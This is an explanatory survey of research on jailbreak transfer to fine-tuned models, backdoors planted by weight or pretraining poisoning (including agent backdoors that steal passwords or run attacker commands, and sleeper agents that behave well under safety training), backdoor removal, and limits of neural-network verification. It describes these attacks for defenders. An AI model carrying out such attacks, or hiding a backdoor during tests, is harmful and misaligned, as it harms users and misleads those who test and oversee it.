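| Model | Captions: best earlier attack | Captions: X-Transfer | Questions: best earlier attack | Questions: X-Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | 22.9% | 53.3% | 13.4% | 28.3% |
| LLaVA-7B | 17.2% | 29.6% | 11.7% | 31.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 12.1% | 28.6% | 6.3% | 17.6% |
| BLIP2 | 13.0% | 64.1% | 17.2% | 53.7% |

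The figures are for one caption dataset (MSCOCO) and one question dataset (OK-VQA). On another question dataset, MiniGPT-4 lost only 4% of its performance, less than under some of the earlier attacks, so transfer is far from certain for any particular model and task.

The team kept the encoders of all four models out of the pool, so these results show a weakness that separately trained encoders share. They don't measure what a model inherits from its parent. An attacker who knew which encoder a product contained could optimise the pattern on that encoder directly and would presumably do better.

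### Jailbreaks that carry over to fine-tuned chat models

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested jailbreaks on chat models and on versions fine-tuned directly from them. Jailbreaks are prompts that make a model answer requests it has learned to refuse. The team took eight public models with 7 to 13 billion parameters (weights), including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and fine-tuned each on five datasets of general instructions, code or mathematics. Without a jailbreak, the original and fine-tuned models refused nearly all harmful requests.

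The attacker in this study has the original model and knows that the target is derived from it, but can't send the target any test messages. A jailbreak counts as a success only if it works on both models. The table gives the lowest and highest average success among the eight model families.

| Attack | What the attacker has | Success on the fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| DAN, a well-known handwritten jailbreak | Neither model | 0% to 9.0% |
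| GCG, a standard way to optimise a prompt | The original model | 9.4% to 39.6% |
| SCAV, the best earlier method on six of the eight families | The original model | 26.2% to 76.4% |
| PGP, the team's own method | The original model | 62.6% to 89.0% |
| GCG, used directly on the target | The fine-tuned model | 29.6% to 70.2% |

PGP did better with access to the original model than GCG did with access to the target itself, though another method, AutoDAN, beat PGP on four of the families when it had the target's weights. PGP favours prompts that produce certain patterns of activity inside the original model. For one Llama 2 model, a simple classifier could predict from those patterns, with about 75% accuracy, whether a jailbreak would still work after fine-tuning.

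Keeping a fine-tuned model secret clearly protects it less than it seems to, but how much less is uncertain. The team fine-tuned lightly, with one pass over each dataset, though they report that attack success stayed largely stable when they varied the number of passes and the learning rate. The original models date from 2023 and 2024. On two larger models with 70 billion parameters, attack success was between 52% and 64%, but the team fine-tuned these only with adapters, which leave the original weights unchanged. They acknowledge that a full fine-tune at that size might give a different result.

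Six common defences made little difference on the four families where the team tested them, and none brought PGP's average success below 47%. The team's own defence, PGP-Guard, lowered it to between 18% and 31%. With PGP-Guard, the company secretly rearranges and rescales the original model's weights before fine-tuning, in a way that leaves its answers unchanged. This result is surprising because a jailbreak that works on the original must also work on a rearranged copy that gives the same answers. All of the protection therefore has to come from fine-tuning taking a different course from the new starting point. A company should test whether that happens with its own model before relying on PGP-Guard.

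### Why clean training leaves a backdoor in place

Fine-tuning lowers a loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from the desired ones on the training examples. If none of the examples contains a backdoor's trigger, the planted behaviour never appears during training and adds nothing to the loss. Training then changes the backdoor only as a side effect of lowering the loss on those examples.

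Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) analyse that side effect in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. Let $\theta$ be the weights, $L_c$ the loss on clean examples, and $L_b$ a loss that is low when the model reliably shows the planted behaviour on seeing the trigger. After one small training step of size $\eta$ on clean examples, the backdoor loss is approximately

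$$L_b(\theta - \eta \nabla L_c) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, \nabla L_b \cdot \nabla L_c$$

The product at the end shows whether the two tasks move the weights in the same direction. If it is positive, ordinary training strengthens the backdoor. If it is negative, the step weakens the backdoor, and if it is close to zero, the step has little effect. How much of the backdoor survives depends on how strong it was at the start and how much it conflicts with the new task.

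In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), Kurita and colleagues planted backdoors in pretrained language models that attackers could still use after someone else had fine-tuned the models. They pointed out that an attacker could offer the altered weights as a copy of a well-known model or as a version for a particular field. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) reported that fine-tuning tended to remove backdoors in a model's higher layers but not those in its first layers.

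Training a model to behave safely may not remove a backdoor either. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) summarises *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues gave models backdoors and then put them through standard safety training. The backdoors could survive training on good examples, training on human preferences, and even adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and then correct it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it behaved well in tests and kept the backdoor.

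### What 250 documents can do

In these early studies, the attacker controlled the model or its later training. An attacker may need much less, because developers pretrain language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into each model's training text. The planted behaviour was to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

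The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough for every size of model. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the attack, even though 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models very hard to poison.

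The finding is worrying because almost anybody can publish 250 web pages, but it covers only a simple backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish. An attacker who types the trigger into a chatbot harms nobody else. But the service fails for other people if the attacker can put the trigger into text that the model reads for them, such as a web page it summarises. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that made a model switch to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

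Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more dangerous behaviour would survive fine-tuning in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of three small models, then fine-tuned each model on only clean data to act as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The poisoning was meant to make the agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker when it saw the trigger.

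| Model size | Trigger that occurs naturally on the target's computers | Rare trigger that an attacker has to insert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The figures are the share of tasks in which the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. This gives higher rates than counting single attempts, but it is reasonable for an agent that works all day. The three stages of clean training after pretraining hardly weakened the backdoor. In the largest model, success with the natural trigger was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so a normal quality test would not have revealed the backdoor.

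The figure of 250 documents doesn't apply to this kind of backdoor. Hu and colleagues' 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. When they used 2,500 documents with the rare trigger, the largest model issued the command in only 1.4% of tasks, though they tested this in only one training run. Success rose with model size in every configuration, and the team expects commercial models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable. They haven't tested this, and commercial developers filter and weight their data in ways the experiment didn't copy.

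### How much survives fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes someone else's finished model faces a different attacker, one who controlled the whole model before release. Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three coding models. When a trigger appeared in the code or task description, the model tried to send a file of passwords to the attacker. The team then trained each model on clean examples, first by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. They also tested a hardened backdoor, which the attacker had strengthened before release to survive later training.

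| Model | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Hardened: after fine-tuning | Hardened: after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning barely changed the rest. Each percentage is based on 100 attempts, so a change of one or two points isn't meaningful. The difference between 20% and 74% is much too large to be due to chance. It depends on what the attacker did before release, which the company can't see.

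The result for the largest model needs some caution because the model solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming tasks before the team planted the backdoor and only 6.7% afterward. A company that checked the model's performance against its published scores would have noticed that something was wrong.

A model's performance doesn't always show that it has a backdoor. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model reveal the application's confidential instructions when the input reaches a certain length. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to classify news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model classified 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean original.

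### Removing a backdoor

If the defender knows the trigger, removing the backdoor can be fairly direct. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs no clean copy of the model. It trains one copy of the backdoored model to answer a prompt with the trigger the same way a second copy answers that prompt without it. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the weights instead, but also assumes that the defender knows the trigger.

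A company that downloads a model doesn't know whether it contains a backdoor or what the trigger would be. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested an indirect remedy on an agent model with 8 billion parameters. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope that the unknown backdoor disappears too.

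Planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals. Others survived wholly or partly, and some were rerouted, so the attacker's trigger set off the behaviour the defender had planted. The second step removed most of the surviving backdoors. After that, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. When the attacker had planted several backdoors at once, the full procedure suppressed 19 of 21.

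These results are good for a defender who knows nothing about the backdoor, but they don't justify calling a model clean. The team built the backdoors themselves and, unlike Zhan and colleagues, didn't harden them against later training. They also found traces of the original trigger in the model's internal activity after its behaviour had returned to normal, and it is unclear whether more training could bring the backdoored behaviour back. A company that uses the method on a suspect model can't tell whether it worked, because it still doesn't know the trigger.

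### What each way of adapting a model preserves

A model can be called "derived from" another whether the company changed every weight, changed none of them, or copied no weights at all.

| How the company makes its model | What it keeps from the original | Jailbreaks that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder with new layers | The whole encoder, unchanged | Not tested |
| Adapter (a small set of added weights) | All original weights, plus a correction | 77.0% |
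| Full fine-tuning | The starting point, though every weight can move | 75.1% |
| Full fine-tuning, then training on human preferences | The same, after more training | 66.9% |
| Quantization to 8 bits, after fine-tuning | All the fine-tuned weights, slightly rounded | 76.3% |
| Quantization to 4 bits, after fine-tuning | All the fine-tuned weights, coarsely rounded | 73.5% |
| Distillation into a new model | Whatever the original's answers reveal | Not tested |

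The percentages are averages over Tan and colleagues' eight model families, each fine-tuned on the same set of general instructions and attacked with PGP. The differences between adapters, full fine-tuning and quantization are too small to matter. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory and is meant to leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is no obvious reason for it to remove a weakness. Training on human preferences lowered the rate, but two thirds of the jailbreaks still worked.

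The fine-tuning method may matter more for backdoors. An adapter can suppress a backdoor without removing it, because the adapter leaves the original weights in place. If a developer later switches the adapter off or replaces it, the backdoor returns at full strength. A backdoor that makes a frozen encoder give a false embedding survives fine-tuning completely, for the same reason that an adversarial picture still works.

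In distillation, a new model (the student) is trained on the answers of an existing one (the teacher). If the student starts from fresh weights and none of the teacher's answers shows the planted behaviour, the student has no example to copy. That makes distillation potentially the cleanest option in the table, but only if nobody has tampered with the material used in the process. Huang, Puri and colleagues cite work by Boisvert and colleagues in which an attacker poisoned a teacher's inputs while it was producing examples, and the student learned a backdoor that stole data.

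### What a model's ancestry shows

A version number usually shows whether an ordinary library is affected by a vulnerability. The nearest equivalent for a fine-tuned model is its lineage, a record of the models and data it came from. A product's name often doesn't reveal that lineage. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Composer 2, a coding model that the software company Cursor built on another company's model, Kimi K2.5.

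A model's lineage predicts some weaknesses better than others. In Tan and colleagues' tests, jailbreaks usually worked best on descendants of the model they were optimised on. But many also succeeded in more than 60% of attempts against models from other families, and jailbreaks optimised on one Qwen model worked better on descendants of a DeepSeek model than on the Qwen model's own descendants. A company should therefore expect an attack to work to some extent if its model descends from the one studied, but it can't assume that an unrelated model is safe.

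Backdoors are more closely tied to a model's lineage, because the connection between a trigger and a behaviour is arbitrary and another model is unlikely to learn it independently. When Hu and colleagues gave clean models the prompts with the trigger, the models never issued the attacker's command. So a company can normally rule out a known backdoor by showing that its model has no link to the poisoned one, through either weights or training data. Two developers who separately train on the same poisoned web pages may both end up with the backdoor.

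Testing the original model doesn't replace testing the fine-tuned one. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists an attack whose backdoor emerges only after the user fine-tunes the model, so a test of the downloaded file might miss it.

The word "affected" fits model weights badly because it suggests a yes-or-no answer, when a derived model can keep 7% or 76% of a backdoor's original success rate. The most informative statement would name the attack and give the number of attempts, the success rate on the derived model and, for comparison, the rate on an unrelated model. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the derived model inherited the weakness or has one that most models share. A company can measure these rates for a published attack, but not for a backdoor whose trigger is unknown.

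Even a 7% rate offers little protection against an attacker who can keep trying, and for a password file the attacker needs to succeed only once.

### The same weakness in two systems

Suppose the furniture retailer uses the same frozen, public image encoder in two systems. A sorting tool files the company's product photographs into folders for chairs, tables and lamps. The customer-service assistant looks at customers' photographs of damaged goods and sends refunds without asking an employee. Researchers then publish a faint pattern that, when added to a picture of intact furniture, makes the encoder give it the embedding of broken furniture. The retailer tests the pattern and finds that it works on 40% of photographs in each system.

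| | Sorting tool | Customer-service assistant |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the weakness it inherits | All of it, since the encoder is frozen | All of it, since the encoder is frozen |
| Who can supply a picture | The retailer's photographers | Any customer |
| What happens if the attack works | A chair ends up in the wrong folder | A customer gets a refund for an intact chair |

Measuring the encoder alone or checking the systems' lineage would give the same result for both, but only the assistant is exploitable. A customer can add the pattern to a photograph of an undamaged chair and ask for a refund, then try another photograph if the first fails.

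To get a refund, the attacker needs a pattern that produces one particular mistake, so the retailer has to test with that kind of pattern. The main X-Transfer results are for a pattern that causes any mistake. Huang, Erfani and colleagues also made patterns that produce a chosen mistake, but the success rates given above don't apply to them. The test should also use the complete system, because the software may shrink or compress a photograph before the encoder receives it, which could weaken the pattern.

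Even if the encoder stays the same, access to it and the consequences of an attack can change independently. If the retailer lets outside furniture makers upload pictures to the sorting tool, strangers can reach the encoder, but they can only misfile their own products. If the retailer later uses the same tool to block listings of recalled products, a seller could use a similar pattern to get a dangerous cot past the check.

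The retailer could have an employee look at each photograph before the assistant issues a refund. This safeguard works better here than approval of an agent's tool calls, because the pattern deceives the encoder but not the employee, who sees an intact chair. The retailer could also let the assistant pay only small refunds without review, which would limit the loss but not block the attack. If neither safeguard is in place, the assistant's supplier should list it as "affected" and recommend one of them, since a fixed version of the encoder may never appear.

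For the sorting tool, the supplier could state that an adversary cannot control the input, as long as only the retailer's photographers supply pictures. That reason is sound for an adversarial pattern, which somebody has to put into the picture, but it can fail for a backdoor. With the natural trigger that Hu and colleagues tested, the attacker published text for the model to learn from before the model existed. The victim's own files later set off the behaviour, so the attacker did not have to send the system anything.

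A company that fears a backdoor of this kind has to limit what the model can do, because controlling who supplies the input won't protect it. The sorting tool can only move photographs between folders, and a backdoor wouldn't change that. For an agent that runs commands, Hu and colleagues recommend a sandbox, minimal permissions, and a list of allowed commands or human approval for risky ones. These measures work whether or not anyone finds the trigger.

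## ACAS Xu and the limits of reachability analysis for language models

A company would have less need to limit what its model can do if it could prove that no input makes the model misbehave. For ordinary code, reachability analysis sometimes provides such a proof, because no input can trigger a flaw in a function that the program never reaches. This analysis has no direct counterpart inside a neural network. A language model passes every token (a word or part of a word) through the same layers and uses nearly all of its weights for every answer. The main exception is the table that turns tokens into numbers, from which the model needs only the rows for the tokens in the text. In a call graph of the model, almost everything would be reachable, whatever the input.

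Mixture-of-experts models look more like programs with branches. Many of their weights belong to groups called experts, and a small component called a router chooses a few experts for each token. An expert that no allowed input could select would be like code that never runs. But the router bases its choice on numbers that earlier layers compute from the text so far. To find out whether any customer's message can select a given expert, an analyst would have to account for what those layers compute for every possible message. Even if some message does select it, the analyst wouldn't know what the model then writes.

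The question therefore becomes which outputs some allowed input can produce. If $f$ is the network, $X$ the set of allowed inputs and $B$ the set of bad outputs, an analyst wants to prove that

$$f(x) \notin B \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

Researchers call a tool that tries to prove such statements a verifier. Verifiers work well on some small networks.

### Proving a bound on the output

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Here is a network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

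$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

Suppose $x_1$ can be anything from 0.4 to 1.0 and $x_2$ anything from 0.1 to 0.3, and an analyst wants to prove that $y$ is always positive. There are infinitely many inputs, so the analyst can't test them one by one. Interval propagation instead works out the lowest and highest value that each step could give:

1. $x_1 - x_2$ lies between $0.4 - 0.3 = 0.1$ and $1.0 - 0.1 = 0.9$. Both are positive, so the ReLU changes nothing.
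2. $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ lies between $-0.5$ and $0.3$. The ReLU turns this into a range from 0 to 0.3, and doubling it gives 0 to 0.6.
3. $y$ therefore lies between $0.1 - 0.6 = -0.5$ and $0.9 - 0 = 0.9$.

The true range of $y$ is 0.1 to 0.8, so $y$ is always positive, but the interval from −0.5 to 0.9 doesn't prove it. The value −0.5 combines the smallest first term, which needs $x_1 = 0.4$, with the largest second term, which needs $x_1 = 1.0$, and no single input can have both values. A false path in a call graph has a similar cause, since the graph includes calls without the conditions that control them.

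Interval propagation is more dependable than a call graph in one respect. A call graph can miss a function that the program looks up by name at run time, but a network of this kind has no hidden calls, so the interval contains every value that $y$ can take, apart from rounding errors. If the interval had been entirely positive, the proof would have been complete.

A verifier can get a better answer by splitting the problem into cases. If $x_1 + x_2$ is at most 1, the second ReLU gives zero and $y = x_1 - x_2$, which is at least 0.1. If $x_1 + x_2$ is more than 1, both ReLUs are active and $y = 2 - x_1 - 3x_2$, which is at least $2 - 1.0 - 0.9 = 0.1$. These two cases cover every input, so $y$ is always positive. Dividing the range of $x_1$ at 0.7, 0.85 and 0.925 also works, because plain interval propagation then gives a positive range for $y$ in all four pieces.

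Both kinds of splitting soon require a lot of computation. A network with $n$ ReLUs can have up to $2^n$ cases. Halving the range of every input produces 32 pieces for a network with five inputs, but $2^{3072}$ for one that takes a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels.

### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored the right manoeuvre for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified aircraft electronics. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers: the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft, and the speeds of both. It scores five instructions (carry on, or turn weakly or strongly to the left or right), and the system selects the one with the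 lowest score.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built Reluplex, a verifier for networks like these. It describes the network as a set of equations and looks for an input that violates a given property. During the search it allows some ReLUs to have the wrong output and corrects them one at a time. It splits the problem into cases only when it has corrected the same ReLU several times. The search ends when it finds a violating input, which disproves the property, or rules out every case, which proves it.

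The team also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so the time needed probably grows exponentially in the worst case. In practice, the number of ReLUs that Reluplex had to split on at once always stayed well below 300. Reluplex solved all eight easy test problems, while none of the five general-purpose solvers in the comparison solved more than three.

| Property | Networks checked | Proved | Violated | Out of time |
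|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for carrying on stays below a set limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| In similar situations, carrying on never gets the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| If the other aircraft is straight ahead, the network never advises carrying on (two properties) | 42 each | All | 0 | 0 |
| Six further properties, each for one network | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

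In total, Reluplex proved 130 of 171 statements, refuted 36 and ran out of time on five. The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours of computing.

Katz and colleagues report that the 35 violations in the second row were later judged acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, so a network that has just advised a turn may keep advising it when the other aircraft is far away. The single violation in the last row was a real fault, because the network's advice for that input differed from the lookup table's. The developers planned to retrain that network.

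Katz and colleagues also checked one network for adversarial inputs, by testing whether small changes to any of five arbitrary inputs could change its advice. For two of the five, changing each input number by at most 0.05 could change the advice, but changing each by at most 0.025 could not. They could prove a similar property for all inputs only on small networks.

These proofs concern the networks' advice. Proving that following the advice prevents collisions would also require a proof about how aircraft move. Reluplex also used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. The team added checks to keep rounding errors small but did not claim that the checks made the results certain.

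### What verifiers could do in 2026

Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems in the July competition. Each tool proved 139 properties and found violations of the other 47, with less than two minutes allowed per problem. The competition also grew, from eight teams and 25 sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) to 11 teams and 30 sets in 2026.

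The table shows how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, did on four of the sets.

| Networks | Weights in each network | Problems | Proved | Violation found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, also image classifiers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

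The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify. VGG16 is about 1,800 times as large as the bigger of the two transformers, yet the tool solved every VGG16 problem. Each problem concerns small changes to one picture, and some let only one pixel change.

The transformer row is the most relevant, because language models are also transformers. The designers of these transformers kept them unusually small, with two or three layers, to make them verifiable, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly. The task was to prove that the answer stays the same if each colour value changes by at most one step out of 255. The X-Transfer pattern that misled many image encoders uses up to 12 steps. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this set, had removed pictures that a simple method could verify and pictures on which a standard attack worked. The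 tool's 61.5% therefore understates how it would do on an unfiltered set.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the competition could not reliably check them. The organisers detect a false proof only when another tool finds a valid violation, and the filtering had removed most problems that have one. ACT was penalised for ten wrong results on other networks, so its perfect score needs independent confirmation.

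Verifiers can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the main part of the competition gave at least one wrong result or invalid violation, including α,β-CROWN, which had one. Vibecheck, the runner-up, had none, although its developers wrote it in two months, largely with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every proof to be in a form that a separate program can check.

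Rounding is also still a problem. Many verifiers prove properties for exact arithmetic, but the network runs on a computer that rounds. An input very close to the limit may violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. In 2026 the organisers tightened their rules. A violation now disproves another tool's result only if it meets the original conditions exactly when run on a fixed version of the software. This makes the verdicts repeatable, but a company that runs the same network on different hardware could still get a different answer in a borderline case.

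### Why verifiers can't yet handle language models

None of the networks that Ladner and colleagues describe generates text. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, is tiny by current standards and, with 124 million weights, slightly smaller than VGG16. But each of its 12 layers contains an attention step, in which the model combines information from different tokens by multiplying numbers that all depend on the input. A verifier has to approximate these multiplications, and the errors grow from layer to layer. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes the resulting bounds as too loose to be informative for language tasks.

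*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tried to certify that GPT-2's next token would stay the same if the numbers that represent a text changed slightly. At a radius of 0.002, it certified 40% of 50 samples. The certificates probably cover no other sentence, because changing even one word normally moves the numbers much further than that.

Even these certificates are not strict proofs, because the method relies on an estimate of the approximation error, which it multiplies by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples, but random tests and attacks showed that some of the certificates were false. After the researchers raised the factor to 2, the same tests found no more false certificates, though a harder test might.

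A real deployment would also need a proof that covers whole answers. A language model adds each token it generates to its input and then runs again, so a verifier would have to carry its bounds through the entire network once for every token of the answer.

One could instead train a model so that its output can never change quickly when its input changes, which would make bounds easier to prove. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that this is not worthwhile, because such training weakens the attention mechanism that makes transformers useful and the guarantees still cover only very small input changes.

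The number of possible prompts is a separate problem. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens, and each extra token multiplies that number by 50,257. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* points out that a verifier which only sends prompts to a model and reads the answers may, in the worst case, have to try them all. A verifier that uses the weights can avoid this only if it can describe a large set of prompts compactly. For pictures, "every colour value within one step of this photograph" compactly describes a useful set, but no similarly simple range of numbers contains all the ways to word a request.

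The sentence classifiers in the competition show one way around this and its limits. One detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Its developers used other software to reword each question in several ways, then used a separate language model to turn every version into 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box that contained all the versions. The verifier's task is to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere inside that box.

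The verifiers settled all 1,080 of these problems, and in 61% of them the box contained a point that the classifier got wrong. Such a point may not correspond to any real sentence, so it could be another false alarm. Conversely, a wording that nobody generated may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the 30 numbers.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* applies a similar approach to guardrails, models that check text for harmful content. It obtains exact proofs by analysing only the last step, in which the guardrail turns its internal numbers into a verdict. The proof covers a region of those numbers but does not establish that harmful texts produce numbers in that region.

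The hardest obstacle may be that nobody has a formal definition of harmful output. The ACAS Xu properties compare scores, so a computer can check any output against them, yet 35 networks violated one of the properties while behaving acceptably. The furniture retailer would like to prove that its assistant never reveals another customer's order details, but the assistant could reveal them in countless wordings. If the retailer defined "harmful" as whatever a second model flags, a proof would show only that the second model, which also makes mistakes, never flags the assistant's output.

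Some properties are easy to define, for example that an e-mail goes only to the address on the customer's own order. But an ordinary program can check the address after the model has written its answer and stop the e-mail if it's wrong, as in the designs for MCP tools that don't rely on the model's behaviour. So the retailer doesn't need a verifier to enforce most of the properties that one could handle.

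### Which outputs a short prompt can produce

Some researchers instead look for outputs that a prompt can produce, which is easier than proving that no prompt can produce them. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) borrow terms from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system into a desired state. Given a text, they call an output reachable if some added prompt makes the model continue the text with that output. The reachable set for length $k$ contains all outputs reachable with prompts of up to $k$ tokens.

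The researchers took texts from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and chose a target for the next token. A program then searched for a prompt of up to ten tokens that would make the model choose the target when placed before the text. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b.

The search succeeded at least 97% of the time when the target was the token that came next in the article, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the 75 tokens that were originally most likely under the model. A few of the tokens that were originally *least* likely became the most likely with a prompt of four tokens or fewer. An output's low probability in ordinary use is therefore poor evidence that an attacker can't produce it.

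The experiment's conditions make it easier than most real attacks:

- The target was a single token, while an attacker who wants a customer's order details needs many tokens in the right order.
- The model always chose its most likely token. Most chatbots add some randomness.
- The added prompt came before the text. In the retailer's assistant, the customer's message comes after the retailer's instructions.
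- The best search methods use the model's weights, which an attacker may not have.

The models also date from 2023. They were tested on continuing encyclopedia articles, so the test didn't measure how well a model resists harmful requests. Still, changing one token can be enough to do damage. If the retailer's program accepts only "refund" and "replacement" from the model, a customer who can change that word can get money for an intact chair.

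The search shows that certain outputs are reachable, but it can't rule out the others, because a better search or a longer prompt might produce them. Ruling them out requires a limit on the reachable set, and Bhargava and colleagues proved one only for a single attention head, which is one small part of one layer. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, with other operations between the layers, and nobody has extended the proof to a whole model of that kind.

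### What 3,000 tests without a failure show

A company that can't prove anything about its model can still test it. Suppose the retailer picks 3,000 customer messages at random and the assistant handles them all safely. If the true failure rate were $p$, the probability of 3,000 safe answers in a row would be $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

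$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

The retailer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. The same shortcut gives a bound of about 0.01% for 30,000 tests without a failure.

This bound is useful for predicting accidents. If the assistant answers 2,000 messages a day and they resemble the test messages, the retailer should expect at most about two failures a day. The bound gives little assurance against an attacker who can keep trying. At a failure rate of exactly 0.1%, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once ($1 - 0.999^{1000}$). To keep that chance below 5%, the rate would have to be about 0.005%, and the retailer would need more than 58,000 tests without a failure to show that the rate was that low.

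The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the 3,000 test messages are rewordings of 30 originals, the model will probably treat many of them alike, and the real bound could be closer to the 10% that 30 tests would give.

Two assistants with the same failure rate can differ in how reliably an attacker can exploit them. Suppose one has a 0.1% chance of failing on every message, and the other always fails on one message in 1,000 and never on the rest. Sending each message once won't distinguish them. But an attacker who finds a message that works on the second assistant can use it every time.

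*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) deals with this by estimating, for each test query, the probability that the model responds with the harmful behaviour, even if it didn't do so when tested. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but a few are higher. The researchers fit a curve to the highest values and extend it to predict how likely the worst queries are to produce the behaviour among the far larger number that users will send.

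They tested the predictions in cases where no query in the evaluation exceeded a chosen danger level but some later ones did. The method predicted the share of dangerous queries well in every setting they tried. The predictions depend heavily on the shape of the curve. The log-normal distribution, a common alternative, moderately underestimated the worst queries and so badly underestimated how often dangerous queries would appear.

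The probability of a complete harmful answer is usually too small to work with, so part of the study used the probability of revealing keywords instead. A company that copied this method would have to choose keywords that really indicate harm. It would also need either access to the model's probabilities or the ability to repeat each query many times.

Such a forecast can be wrong if the curve changes shape beyond the tested range. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to bound the probability of rare harmful outputs without relying on such a forecast. It also describes two other ways to study rare behaviour. Højmark and colleagues break the estimate into parts that are easier to measure, and Zhao and colleagues use a model trained to predict harm to steer the sampling towards dangerous answers.

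Engineers have long used a related technique, importance sampling, to estimate rare failures in other systems. They test dangerous cases more often than those cases would normally occur, then correct the estimate for the oversampling. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* describes adapting the technique to language models as a problem that is still open.

### Attackers who search

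These statistical methods assume that future inputs will resemble the test inputs, but an attacker deliberately chooses inputs that don't. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the assistant fails on message $x$, random tests estimate the average of $p(x)$ over ordinary customers' messages. The attacker looks for the message with the highest $p(x)$, and the average puts almost no limit on that maximum when there are $10^{47}$ or more possible messages.

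A backdoor is the clearest example. If the trigger is a string that no ordinary customer would type, it will not appear in 3,000 random customer messages, or even in 3 million. The retailer's estimate of the failure rate for ordinary customers would be correct even if the attacker succeeded every time.

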